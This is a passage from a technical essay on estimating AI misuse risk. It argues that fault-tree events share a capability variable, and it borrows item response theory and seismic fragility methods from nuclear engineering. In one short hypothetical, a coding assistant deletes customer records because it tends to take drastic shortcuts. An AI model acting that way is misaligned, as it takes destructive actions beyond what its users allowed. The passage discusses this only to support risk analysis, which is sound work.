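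Assuming independence understates the risk from steps in a row far more than it overstates the risk from alternative routes. The chance that at least one of k routes works is at least the chance of the best single route and at most the sum of the chances of all k. If the routes are equally likely to work, assuming independence can therefore overstate the risk by a factor of k at most. With ten routes in the invented case, it gives 0.46 instead of 0.19, which is about 2.5 times too high. For four steps in a row, it understated the risk by a factor of more than 500.

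Opposite errors in the same tree therefore rarely cancel. If a group can enter a network by either of the two routes and must then complete one more step, the true probability is 0.038, but a calculation that assumes independence gives 0.0068. The overstatement at the OR gate offsets some of the understatement at the AND gate, but the result is still too low by a factor of 5.6. For a tree with many alternative routes followed by a single capability-dependent step, the result could be more accurate, or even too high. The analyst has to calculate the whole tree at each value of θ to find out.

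Li proves that pairwise information can't determine the probability that three or more stages all occur, so correcting each pair of events for its correlation isn't enough. Two fair coins show why. Let A be heads on the first coin, B heads on the second, and C the event that the coins match. Any two of these events are independent, so each pair occurs a quarter of the time. All three also occur together a quarter of the time, because two heads always match, but multiplying their probabilities gives an eighth. If C is instead the event that the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but all three never occur together. Even a complete table of pairwise correlations may therefore not determine the risk of a four-step attack. Averaging over θ avoids the problem because it gives the probability of any combination directly.

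### Earlier work on the same error

Risk analysts have known about this error for decades. Drouin and colleagues credit George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan's 1981 paper, *Pitfalls in risk calculations*, with describing the state-of-knowledge correlation, the link between components whose failure rates come from the same data.

Drouin and colleagues reproduce the argument with two valves that must both fail to open before a system fails. Both valves have the same uncertain failure probability X, so the average chance that both fail is

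E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

This is the covariance formula with two identical curves. In data from Apostolakis and Kaplan, the average failure probability is 0.0015. Squaring it gives 2.3 in a million, while the true figure is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high. Ignoring the correlation also makes the variance of the result, a measure of its uncertainty, about fifty times too small, so an analyst would report too low a risk with far too much confidence.

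A few years later, software engineers met the same mathematics. To make critical software more reliable, several teams can write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that versions written without any contact generally do not fail independently, although engineers had hoped they would. The paper measures how hard an input is by the proportion of programmers whose versions would get it wrong. Two separately written versions fail independently on any given input, but averaged over inputs, they do so only if every input that arises in practice is equally hard.

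Their coin example is a small version of the calculation above. Two coins each have a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails together with probability 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 given by multiplying their separate probabilities.

Eckhardt and Lee also showed that rare failures can be strongly dependent. In one hypothetical population of programs, almost 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. Independence predicts that five versions with a majority vote would cut failures by more than five orders of magnitude, but the correct figure is about two orders of magnitude. To get the failure probability below one in a billion, the designer would need seventeen versions rather than the five that independence predicts.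 Analysts of AI harm likewise can't dismiss dependence on the grounds that each event is unlikely, because its effect depends on how much the probability varies relative to its average.

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986 supported the theory. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than they would have if the versions failed independently (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Voting still helped, as groups of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some individual programs.

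Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the chance of versions failing together then depends on a covariance between the methods. When this covariance is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. The counterpart in a misuse tree is a pair of events whose capability curves slope in opposite directions.

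*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems and found that they often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting gave less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one. Programs from the same model were more likely to fail together than programs from different models, which is some evidence that sharing a model makes joint failure more likely, beyond the effect of task difficulty.

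People and language models overlap less in what they find hard. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports that pairing a program written by a person with one written by a model improved reliability by factors of about 2.3, 8.2 and 15.2 on three programming tasks. The covariance can evidently differ widely between tasks, even when the two sources of programs stay the same.

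## Choose a measure of capability

So far, θ has only been a label such as weak or strong. To build a tree for a real AI model, the analyst has to estimate θ from test results. Most methods for this are based on *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing that uses one set of answers to estimate both each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty.

### Item response theory

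The simplest version gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The probability that the model completes the task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The model's chance of success on a task depends only on the gap between its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b. The chance is 50% when θ equals b, 73% when θ is one unit above b, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. The odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are exp(θ − b), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds on every task by about 2.7. Statisticians call this unit a *logit*.

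This is the one-parameter model, because each task has a single number attached to it. The two-parameter model adds a slope a for each task:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a model's ability θ is two units above a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 73% when the task's slope is 0.5, 88% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2. When the slope is steep, a little more ability turns likely failure into likely success. When the slope is near zero, weak and strong models do about equally well, so the result is almost no help in estimating θ.

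Nobody observes θ or b directly. The analyst starts with a table of passes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each task, and looks for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Some cells can be empty if enough models have tasks in common. In this made-up example, the tasks within each set are equally hard and every slope is 1:

| | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed |
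|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 of 20 | Not tested |
| Middle model | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| New model | Not tested | 16 of 20 |

On the easy tasks, the old model's odds of passing are 1 (ten passes to ten failures) and the middle model's are 4 (sixteen to four). The middle model is therefore more capable by the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39 units. Its odds drop to 1 on the hard tasks, so those are 1.39 units harder. The new model's odds on the hard tasks are 4, so it is 1.39 units more capable than the middle model.

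If the old model's ability is set to 0, the three models have abilities of 0, 1.39 and 2.77, and the easy and hard tasks have difficulties of 0 and 1.39. The new model should then pass 94% of the easy tasks and the old model 20% of the hard ones, although neither model has been tested on those tasks.

Here four results determine four unknown numbers exactly. Real tables have far more results than unknowns, so a computer searches for the best fit. It estimates each task's slope from how sharply the pass rate rises between weaker and stronger models. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to a table only 51% full. When they deleted half of the results and refitted the two-parameter model, the ranking of the AI models barely changed.

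Setting the old model's ability to 0 was arbitrary, because adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the gaps between them, and so the probabilities, the same. The unit is arbitrary too, because an analyst can multiply every ability and difficulty by ten and divide every slope by ten without changing any prediction.

The builders of a capability index choose its zero and its unit. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, gives the model Kimi K2.7 a score of 0 and counts ten points per logit. The Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag*. Because the zero is chosen, a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80, and a 10% rise in the index has no meaning.

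The choice of scale doesn't affect a fault tree if the capability distribution and the capability curves use the same scale. The error from multiplying marginal probabilities depends on how much each probability grows per standard deviation of θ, which is the same on any scale.

### Four candidate measures

The most direct measure is the score on one benchmark from the same field as the harm. For the ransomware tree, this could be Cybench, a set of professional-level security puzzles from four hacking competitions. Such a score is easy to obtain, but it separates models well only over a limited range of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard distinguishes well only between models near that level. Using questions of more varied difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

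Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. After that, the strongest models get nearly the same score, even if some would help an attacker much more than others. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model has the same limitation at its top capability level, where both benchmarks are saturated.

A combined index covers a wider range. Epoch AI, a research group, builds its index from 41 benchmarks, linking old and new ones through models tested on both, like the middle model in the example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which can compare models released years apart. Because an index value is abstract, Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it into the expected score on each benchmark.

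A general index also includes abilities that have little to do with the harm. The mix of benchmarks can change which model comes first. Liu and colleagues' fit ranked Claude Opus 4.5 highest, while Epoch AI's ranked Gemini 3 Pro highest. Versions of the index for a single field reduce this problem. In Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch also has a cyber version, which uses security benchmarks that are not in the general index. All the field versions are scaled to the general one, so they can't show whether models are improving faster in one field than in another.

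METR's *time horizon* has a more natural unit. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. Liu and colleagues connected it to item response theory using METR's 170 timed tasks. They found that a task's difficulty b rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the human time (R² = 0.81), and that each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. A time horizon is therefore roughly an ability θ expressed in hours, and doubling it adds about 0.85 to θ.

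Timing people is expensive, though, and the horizon depends on the success rate that the analyst requires. Liu and colleagues estimated that the best models of 2025 could do tasks of up to about two and a half hours with 50% success, but mostly tasks of less than an hour with 80% success. The link to human time was also looser in cybersecurity, where predicted times on Cybench were within a factor of two of the real ones for 92% of tasks, but R² was only 0.45. Length is probably a poor guide to the difficulty of some steps in an attack, such as writing a phishing email, which takes minutes whether or not the email fools anyone.

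The last option is to choose tasks that resemble the steps of the harm, run several models on them, and fit θ to the results. For ransomware, the tasks might include finding a flaw in a test server and repairing broken encryption code. This measure is the most relevant of the four, but someone has to build the tasks and pay for the runs. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running one agent (a model with its scaffold) on a single software benchmark at $350 to $500.

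They also show how to reduce the number of runs by treating an agent's ability as the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's. This split lets the fault tree handle tools separately. For a new pairing of a familiar model and scaffold, the sum gave about as accurate an estimate as running ten randomly chosen tasks.

For the ransomware tree, a cyber index is a sensible default, but an ability estimate fitted to chosen tasks is better if the budget allows. If the chosen tasks include some from public benchmarks, the analyst can use the same scale for models tested only on the public tasks. A general index is a fallback for models with no security results.

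### How much one number explains

Using a single θ assumes that a model that is better at one step is better at the others too. Two studies of AI agents give this assumption considerable support. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) fitted the one-parameter model to results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks, drawn from 17 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, cybersecurity and other areas. The fit had an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a 93.7% chance of being given a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one.

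That figure somewhat overstates how well the model predicts, because Krsteski and Meyer calculated it on the same results they used to fit the model. A fairly high AUC is also possible with little information about the tasks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced 0.715, and giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806. AUC measures only whether the probabilities are in the right order, while a fault tree needs their actual values.

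In a stricter test, Ge and colleagues predicted results for pairings of model and scaffold that they had left out of the fit. Their predictions reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for predictions based only on how often other agents solved each task. When they left out entire benchmarks, the best AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.74, probably mostly because they had to estimate each task's difficulty from its description and files. An analyst would also have to estimate the difficulty of an attack step that nobody has tested.

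Other researchers start with scores on whole benchmarks and use factor analysis or similar methods to find how few underlying variables could explain the correlations between them. The strongest variable explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and 75% among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). It explained almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which found up to three variables stronger than chance would produce. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one variable may dominate because language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text.

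Researchers disagree about how many further variables there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier study that found three and another that found two. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, mentions a third study that found eight and points out that the count depends on the statistical rule as well as the data.

Zhu's study shows that two reasonable tests can disagree. One variable explained 79% of the variation in the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, and the standard rule for counting variables gave a count of one. Zhu then hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others. On four benchmarks of professional and agent work, a single average score explained 77% of the variation and a profile of three variables explained 81%. The profile did no better than the average with another family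 of prediction methods, but those methods were less accurate overall.

The general variable partly reflects progress over time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in it. Removing the effect of date reduced the variable's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 75% to 60%, although the margin of error was wide. A single number is therefore likely to work better when the capability distribution covers several generations of models, as it does in a forecast, than when it covers rival models released in the same month.

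The clearest evidence for a second ability comes from planning tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested eleven open-weight models on 1,040 problems. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a version with two abilities, in which the chance of success is the product of two logistic curves:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

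Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to judge which actions are possible now and what each would lead to. They hardly affected the ability to work out which goals are reachable at all and what any successful plan must pass through.

Multiplying the curves means a strength in one ability can't make up for a weakness in the other. If a model is two units above what a task needs in the first ability and two units below in the second, its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%. If the abilities could compensate for each other, the surplus and the shortfall would cancel and the chance would be 50%. A version with two compensating abilities was little better at predicting results than a version with one ability.

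Adding the second ability modestly raised the share of held-out results that the fit predicted correctly, from 84.7% to 86.1%. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the study gives little evidence about whether the most capable models have the same weakness. The main implication for a fault tree is that scores on a benchmark of the first ability could keep rising while a step that needs the second became no easier.

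### What a score takes for granted

Two analysts can agree on every test result and still reach different estimates of a model's capability if they use different measures. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every measure rests on a theory of what capability is. An average score treats capability as performance on a particular set of questions. Item response theory treats it as a hidden quantity that produces the answers. Other methods treat it as a list of separate skills, and a question may require all of them, like an AND gate, or any one of them, like an OR gate.

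In Jo and Wilson's experiments, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Two skill-based methods also led to different conclusions about the models' social reasoning. One attributed poor results to weak social reasoning, while the other attributed some of them to a lack of world knowledge.

All these theories come from research on people, and they treat unexplained errors as random. But AI models often make systematic errors when the wording or context of a question changes. If all the test items use a similar format that the model handles poorly, adding items will not correct the estimate of θ.

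The analyst should therefore write down what a higher θ means and which conditions the tests held fixed. It is also worth calculating the tree with a second measure if possible. The capability curves need refitting for that measure because a curve fitted to average scores, for example, doesn't apply to a time horizon.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some events depend on a model's *propensity*, its tendency to behave in a certain way. A coding assistant might delete customer records because it misunderstood an instruction, which is a failure of capability. It might also delete them because it tends to take drastic shortcuts, which a more capable assistant could also do.

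*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual curve from item response theory doesn't suit propensities. On that curve, more ability never makes success less likely, but both too much and too little of a propensity can cause failure. In one example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third.

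They therefore multiply a rising logistic curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only within an "ideal band". As the upper end of the band goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added propensities to capabilities, their predictions of test results improved only slightly, by about 0.02 in AUC. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was similar when they predicted results on a held-out benchmark and close to zero otherwise. Propensities may still matter for harm, because most benchmarks give a model little opportunity to show a dangerous tendency. The team expects propensities to matter more in long agent tasks and social settings. It also found that instructions could quite reliably shift most of the tendencies it measured, so a propensity measured under the developer's instructions may not hold under an attacker's.

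In the ransomware tree, the model's ability to repair the encryption code belongs in θ, and whether it complies with a request to do so belongs in safeguard failure. Tests can easily mix the two. If a model refuses half of the security tasks and the tester records those refusals as failures, θ will be too low for an attacker who gets past the refusals. The tree would also count the refusals twice, in θ and in safeguard failure. The tester should remove refusals before fitting θ, either by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse or by excluding the refused tasks.

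### From a test item to a step in an attack

Real tasks usually involve more complexity and variety than test items, as Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. For example, a Cybench puzzle has a solution, and the agent knows it has succeeded when it finds a hidden string of text, while a company's network may have no usable flaw and its staff may notice the intruder. Prunty and colleagues had language models rate the mental demands of 19,535 benchmark items on a scale from 0 to 5. After they combined the ratings into eight broad abilities, no item reached level 5 on any of them, and few reached level 4.

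Tests can also score work incorrectly. Ge and colleagues note that coding tests sometimes accept incomplete solutions or check for things that aren't in the instructions. They cite research that found such flaws can misstate agents' performance by up to 100%.

In item response theory, a step in an attack is another item, but nobody has measured its difficulty. Suppose the new model in the earlier example, with an ability of 2.77, has to complete such a step. It has an 80% chance of success if the step is as hard as the hard test tasks, and a 35% chance if the step is two units harder. When no model has ever completed a step, the results can't show how difficult it is, because any high enough difficulty would explain the failures. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that every model had failed.

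The gap between tests and reality can make the steps' outcomes depend on each other. Suppose every step is harder than its test version by the same unknown amount g. The model's margin at each step is then θ − (b + g), which equals (θ − g) − b, as if the model were less able by g. An analyst can account for uncertainty about g by widening the capability distribution. If θ and g are independent and each has a standard deviation of one unit, θ − g has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Adding an independent allowance to each step would miss this dependence. A difficulty that affects only one step, such as an unusually alert employee, belongs in the curve for that step.

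### When to use two or three abilities

A single ability, θ, is usually the best starting point. A second is worth adding if the steps fall into groups that need clearly different skills, some models are much stronger in one group than in the other, and the extra ability noticeably changes the answer. For example, persuading an employee and finding a software flaw might need separate abilities. A direct test is to check whether results in the same group remain correlated once θ is known.

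The analyst should not assume that the two abilities are independent. When Zhu fitted three variables after removing the effect of release date, two of the three pairs still had correlations of about 0.7.

The earlier two-step attack succeeded with probability 0.025 under one shared θ and 0.0035 under independence. If each step instead depends on a separate ability, each with the same 0.1 probability of being high and a correlation of 0.7 between them, the probability is 0.019. When all steps must succeed, one shared θ is therefore the safer simplification, because it overstates the risk by about a third here, while independence understates it by a factor of more than five.

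Measuring more abilities also takes more data and more judgements. If experts consider five levels of each ability, they make five estimates for a step that depends on one ability, 25 for a step that depends on two and 125 for a step that depends on three. The analyst can save much of this work by assigning each step to a single ability where possible.

Even projects that set out to separate abilities have had to merge some. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities. They dropped two because the language models that rated the tasks disagreed too much about them, and merged the other 16 into eight because tasks tended to demand several at once. Huang and colleagues tried up to four planning abilities, but 85% of the total improvement in fit came from adding the second.

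## Give each event a capability curve, as earthquake engineers do with ground motion

Once the analyst has a scale for θ, they need the probability of each basic event at every point on it. Nuclear engineers faced a very similar problem in the late 1970s, when they began to estimate the risk that earthquakes pose to power stations. An earthquake shakes every pump, tank and wall in a station at once, so their failures can't be independent. The engineers gave each component a curve showing how likely it is to fail at each strength of shaking. Analysts of AI harm can use almost the same mathematics.

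### Hazard curves and fragility curves

A seismic *hazard curve* gives, for any strength of shaking, the average number of times per year that the ground at a site will shake at least that hard. Engineers usually measure strength as peak acceleration in units of g, the acceleration of a falling object. *Validation of Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments of Nuclear Power Plants* (Ellingwood, 1994) reports that at sites in the eastern United States, doubling the acceleration typically reduces this frequency by a factor of five to eleven.

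A *fragility curve* describes one component. If the peak acceleration is a, the component fails with probability

F(a) = Φ(ln(a/A)/β)

Here A is the component's median capacity, the acceleration at which it has a 50% chance of failing, and β determines how gradually the probability rises. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, Φ(−2) is about 2%, Φ(−1) is about 16%, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The formula uses a logarithm because engineers estimate capacity by multiplying the plant's design strength by a series of uncertain safety factors.

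Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, give the example of a component with a median capacity of 1.27g and a β of 0.4. A plant might have two or three of these, any one of which is enough to keep it safe:

| Peak acceleration | One fails | Two both fail | Three all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85g | 15.7% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
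| 1.25g | 48.4% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| 2.50g | 95.5% | 91.3% | 87.0% |

Within each row, Budnitz and colleagues multiply, because they assume that the components fail independently once the strength of shaking is known. Engineers solve the whole fault tree in this way at many strengths, weight each answer by how often shaking of that strength occurs, and add up the results:

Yearly frequency of the top event = ∫ P(top event | a) h(a) da

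The term h(a) da is the yearly frequency of shaking between a and a + da, calculated from the slope of the hazard curve.

At one site, a single component fails about 4.3 times in 100 million years, two fail together 1.3 times, and three fail together 0.7 times. Adding a second component therefore reduces the frequency of total failure by a factor of only 3.4, and at another site by only 2.1. A backup usually helps far more against ordinary breakdowns. It helps little here because an earthquake strong enough to break one component will often break the other, even though only the shaking connects them.

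Most of the risk comes from a limited range of shaking. Ellingwood considers a typical component whose median capacity is four times the shaking the plant was designed for. About 90% of its failures come from shaking between roughly two and five times the design level, because weaker earthquakes do little damage and stronger ones are very rare.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Engineers split β into randomness (βR, the aleatory part) and lack of knowledge (βU, the epistemic part). Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can differ in duration and rhythm, which adds to βR. Uncertainty about the median capacity adds to βU, for instance when the engineer used a simplified model of the building or test results from a similar pump. Ellingwood notes that the boundary between the two isn't always clear.

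The result is a family of curves, each with spread βR and a different possible median. Averaging them gives a single curve with

β = √(βR² + βU²)

The single curve is enough for calculating average risk. The split matters when someone wants to know what level of shaking a component can withstand. The median capacity is a poor answer, since a component shaken that hard has an even chance of failing. Engineers instead use the capacity at which they have *high confidence of a low probability of failure*:

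C = A × exp(−1.645(βR + βU))

At acceleration C, the engineer is 95% confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5%. For a tank with a median capacity of 0.7g, a βR of 0.20 and a βU of 0.30, C is 0.31g, less than half the median.

One shortcut for finding C for a whole tree is to take the highest value among the components at each AND gate and the lowest at each OR gate. Ellingwood compared this shortcut with full calculations for three US plants. It was within 5% for Maine Yankee, but gave 0.37g instead of 0.32g for Limerick, and 0.31g instead of 0.45g for one type of accident at Millstone 3. Because the shortcut can overstate a plant's strength, Ellingwood advises against using it without a full calculation.

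### The same calculation with capability

An analyst of AI harm can replace each term with a counterpart:

| Earthquakes | AI harm |
|---|---|
| Peak ground acceleration, a | Capability, θ |
| Hazard curve | Capability distribution, together with the yearly number of attempts |
| Fragility curve | Capability curve |
| Median capacity, A | m, the capability at which the event has a 50% chance |
| Spread, β | s, the spread of the capability curve |
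| Randomness, βR | sR, from luck and differences between targets |
| Lack of knowledge, βU | sU, from doubt about the value of m |
| High-confidence capacity, C | m − 1.645(sR + sU) |

The capability curve is

p(θ) = Φ((θ − m)/s)

The curve needs no logarithm because capability scales such as the Epoch index already behave like logarithms. It has almost the same shape as the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with m as the difficulty and a slope of about 1.7/s.

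The hazard curve has the least exact counterpart. It gives a frequency per year, while a capability distribution gives probabilities that add up to one. To get a yearly frequency in an AI tree, the analyst multiplies the number of attempts per year by the average probability of success. If the number of attempts also changes with θ, the analyst has to multiply at each value of θ before averaging.

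In an invented case, θ has a normal distribution with mean 150 and standard deviation 10. The top event requires two basic events, each with m = 170 and s = 10. The table solves this small tree at several values of θ, using the height of the normal curve to set the weights:

| θ | Weight | One event | Both events | Weight × both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 24.2% | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.00% |
| 150 | 39.9% | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
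| 160 | 24.2% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 0.61% |
| 170 | 5.4% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 1.35% |
| 180 | 0.4% | 84.1% | 70.8% | 0.31% |
| 190 | 0.01% | 97.7% | 95.5% | 0.01% |

The last column adds up to about 2.3%, the probability that both events happen. Averaging the "one event" column with the same weights gives each event a marginal probability of 7.9%. Multiplying the two marginals gives 0.6%, which is too low by a factor of 3.7.

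Models at 170 and above have less than 6% of the weight but account for almost three-quarters of the joint probability. As with earthquakes, most of the risk comes from levels that are well above average but not extremely rare. If experts have time to judge the events at only a few capability levels, those are the levels to ask about.

The high-confidence value also applies to capability curves. Suppose the spread of 10 combines an sR of 6 and an sU of 8 (√(36 + 64) = 10). The value is then 170 − 1.645 × 14 = 147. If tests put a new model at 140, the analyst can be confident that each event is unlikely. A model at 150 is slightly above the high-confidence value, even though the best estimate of each event's probability is only 2.3%.

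Some AI events need a curve with a different shape. Shaking never makes a pump stronger, but greater capability makes some events less likely, such as a coding assistant misreading an instruction. The curve for such an event falls, so the analyst uses Φ((m − θ)/s). Fragility curves also run from almost zero to almost one, while an attack step can succeed without any AI and can fail however good the AI is. In the published ransomware model, for example, the chance of initial access rises only from 60% to 77%. A curve with a floor c and a ceiling d can represent this:

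p(θ) = c + (d − c)Φ((θ − m)/s)

Earthquake engineers also use a single number, peak acceleration, because it is convenient. Ellingwood points out that it is a poor guide to structural damage, which also depends on how long the shaking lasts and how many strong cycles it has. Part of the spread in each fragility curve accounts for what peak acceleration leaves out. Likewise, because θ reduces capability to one number, the s of a capability curve has to account for skills that θ measures badly.

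### The correlation that follows from the curves

For the basic curve without a floor or ceiling, a short formula gives how strongly a shared θ links two events. Each event can be modelled as having a hidden threshold and happening if θ is above it. The threshold is normally distributed across attempts, with mean m and standard deviation s. The chance that it lies below a given θ is then Φ((θ − m)/s), which is the capability curve.

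Call the distance from the threshold up to θ the event's margin. The event happens when its margin is positive. Across the capability distribution, the margin has mean μ − m and variance σ² + s², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of θ. The marginal probability is therefore

P(event) = Φ((μ − m)/√(σ² + s²))

In the invented case this is Φ(−20/√200) = Φ(−1.41), or 7.9%, as before.

The two events have separate thresholds, but both margins contain the same θ. If the thresholds are independent, the covariance of the margins is just the variance of θ, σ². Dividing by the variance of a margin gives their correlation:

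ρ = σ²/(σ² + s²)

If the events have different spreads, s₁ and s₂, the denominator becomes √((σ² + s₁²)(σ² + s₂²)). If one curve rises and the other falls, ρ is negative.

In the invented case, ρ = 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. The next table changes s while adjusting m to keep each marginal probability at 7.9%:

| Spread s | Implied correlation | Probability of both events |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.2% |
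| 10 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.1% |
| Curves completely flat | 0 | 0.6% |

The events are strongly dependent when uncertainty about the model's capability is large compared with uncertainty about everything else that decides whether they happen. If tests halved σ to 5 and s stayed at 10, the correlation would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

This ρ is the correlation between the hidden margins. The correlation between the events, counting each as one if it happens and zero if it doesn't, is only 0.23 in the invented case. An analyst who asks experts for "the correlation" should say which one. It is probably easier to ask how likely the second event is once the first has happened, which here is 29%.

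Earthquake engineers use the same kind of ratio, but to measure the dependence that remains between two components once the level of shaking is fixed. *A new methodology for modeling explicit seismic common cause failures* (Jung, Hwang and Park, 2020) defines this correlation as the variance the components share divided by the product of their total spreads.

### Dependence left after fixing the ground motion

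Component failures can still be dependent when the peak acceleration is known. Two identical tanks side by side may both be weaker than the engineer thinks, or a building may amplify the shaking for everything inside it. For decades, most engineers have handled this with a rule of thumb that Michael Bohn of Sandia National Laboratories developed. They assume that identical components in the same place always fail together and that all others fail independently. Bohn's original rules included intermediate values for how components respond to shaking, but almost nobody used them.

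Budnitz and colleagues reviewed ten plant studies to find out how much this simplification matters. Changing the assumption about dependence typically changed the estimated frequency of core damage by 30% to 60%, and in some plants by almost a factor of two. For some important accident sequences, the frequency changed by a factor of two to four. The effect was small where one component's failure was enough to cause most of the core damage, because dependence matters only when several components must fail together.

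Ellingwood reached a similar conclusion about overall risk in an older study. Across the three plants, the mean results changed by a factor of two or less under several modelling assumptions, including correlation between components. But the study tested correlation only at Limerick, where most of the core-damage risk came from failures that could each cause core damage alone. Even perfect correlation between all the components made a negligible difference there. Ellingwood expected a larger effect in plants where several components have to fail together.

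The Limerick result therefore offers little reassurance about a misuse tree, since an attacker usually has to complete several steps. Budnitz and colleagues calculated a more relevant case, in which three identical components must all fail. The frequency is about 1.0 in a million per year if the failures are independent at each strength of shaking, and 4.2 in a million if the components always fail together.

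To find a value between those extremes, Budnitz and colleagues recommend the *Reed–McCann method*, which John Reed, Martin McCann and colleagues proposed in 1985. The engineer looks for causes that two components share, such as the same building or the same type of anchor bolt, and divides each component's βR and βU into shared and separate parts. A simulation then draws a median capacity for each component and multiplies both by the same randomly drawn correction factor. For each draw, the engineer calculates the joint probability of failure, averaging over the shared randomness. Engineers already treat ground motion in the same way, by fixing what the events have in common, multiplying their probabilities, and averaging over the possible values of the shared cause.

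In one example, two identical tanks each have a βR of 0.20 and a βU of 0.30, and they have a shared component of 0.15 in each. The components combine as squares, so the shared variance is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 and the total is 0.20² + 0.30² = 0.13, which gives a correlation of 0.35 by Jung and colleagues' formula. Budnitz and colleagues estimate that both tanks fail 1.9 times in a million years, compared with 1.6 if they were independent and 3.8 if they always failed together.

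The 1.9 is a rough figure because the simulation used only ten draws. In a variation with more shared uncertainty, increasing the shared randomness lowered the estimate from 2.9 to 2.4, when it should have raised it. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026) repeated the tank example with different numbers of draws in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* and found that the results stabilized with about thirty or more.

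Korlapati and colleagues also applied the method to equipment in a real plant. Engineers there had used the weakest component's capacity for its whole group, which assumes that the group always fails together. For two electrical cabinets on different floors, this gave a median capacity of 1.22g. Allowing for partial dependence reduced it to 1.13g, because either cabinet might fail first. The same change reduced the capacity of a steam generator's supports from 1.35g to 1.23g.

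Korlapati and colleagues called these differences non-negligible but did not calculate how they affect accident frequency. On a typical hazard curve from the eastern United States, a 7% to 9% reduction in capacity would make failure very roughly a quarter more frequent, which is well within Ellingwood's factor of two. The more useful lesson is that assuming perfect dependence isn't always cautious, because dependence lowers the estimated risk at an OR gate.

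An analyst of AI harm can add remaining dependence to the correlation formula. If the two events' thresholds share a variance of c² out of their total s², then

ρ = (σ² + c²)/(σ² + s²)

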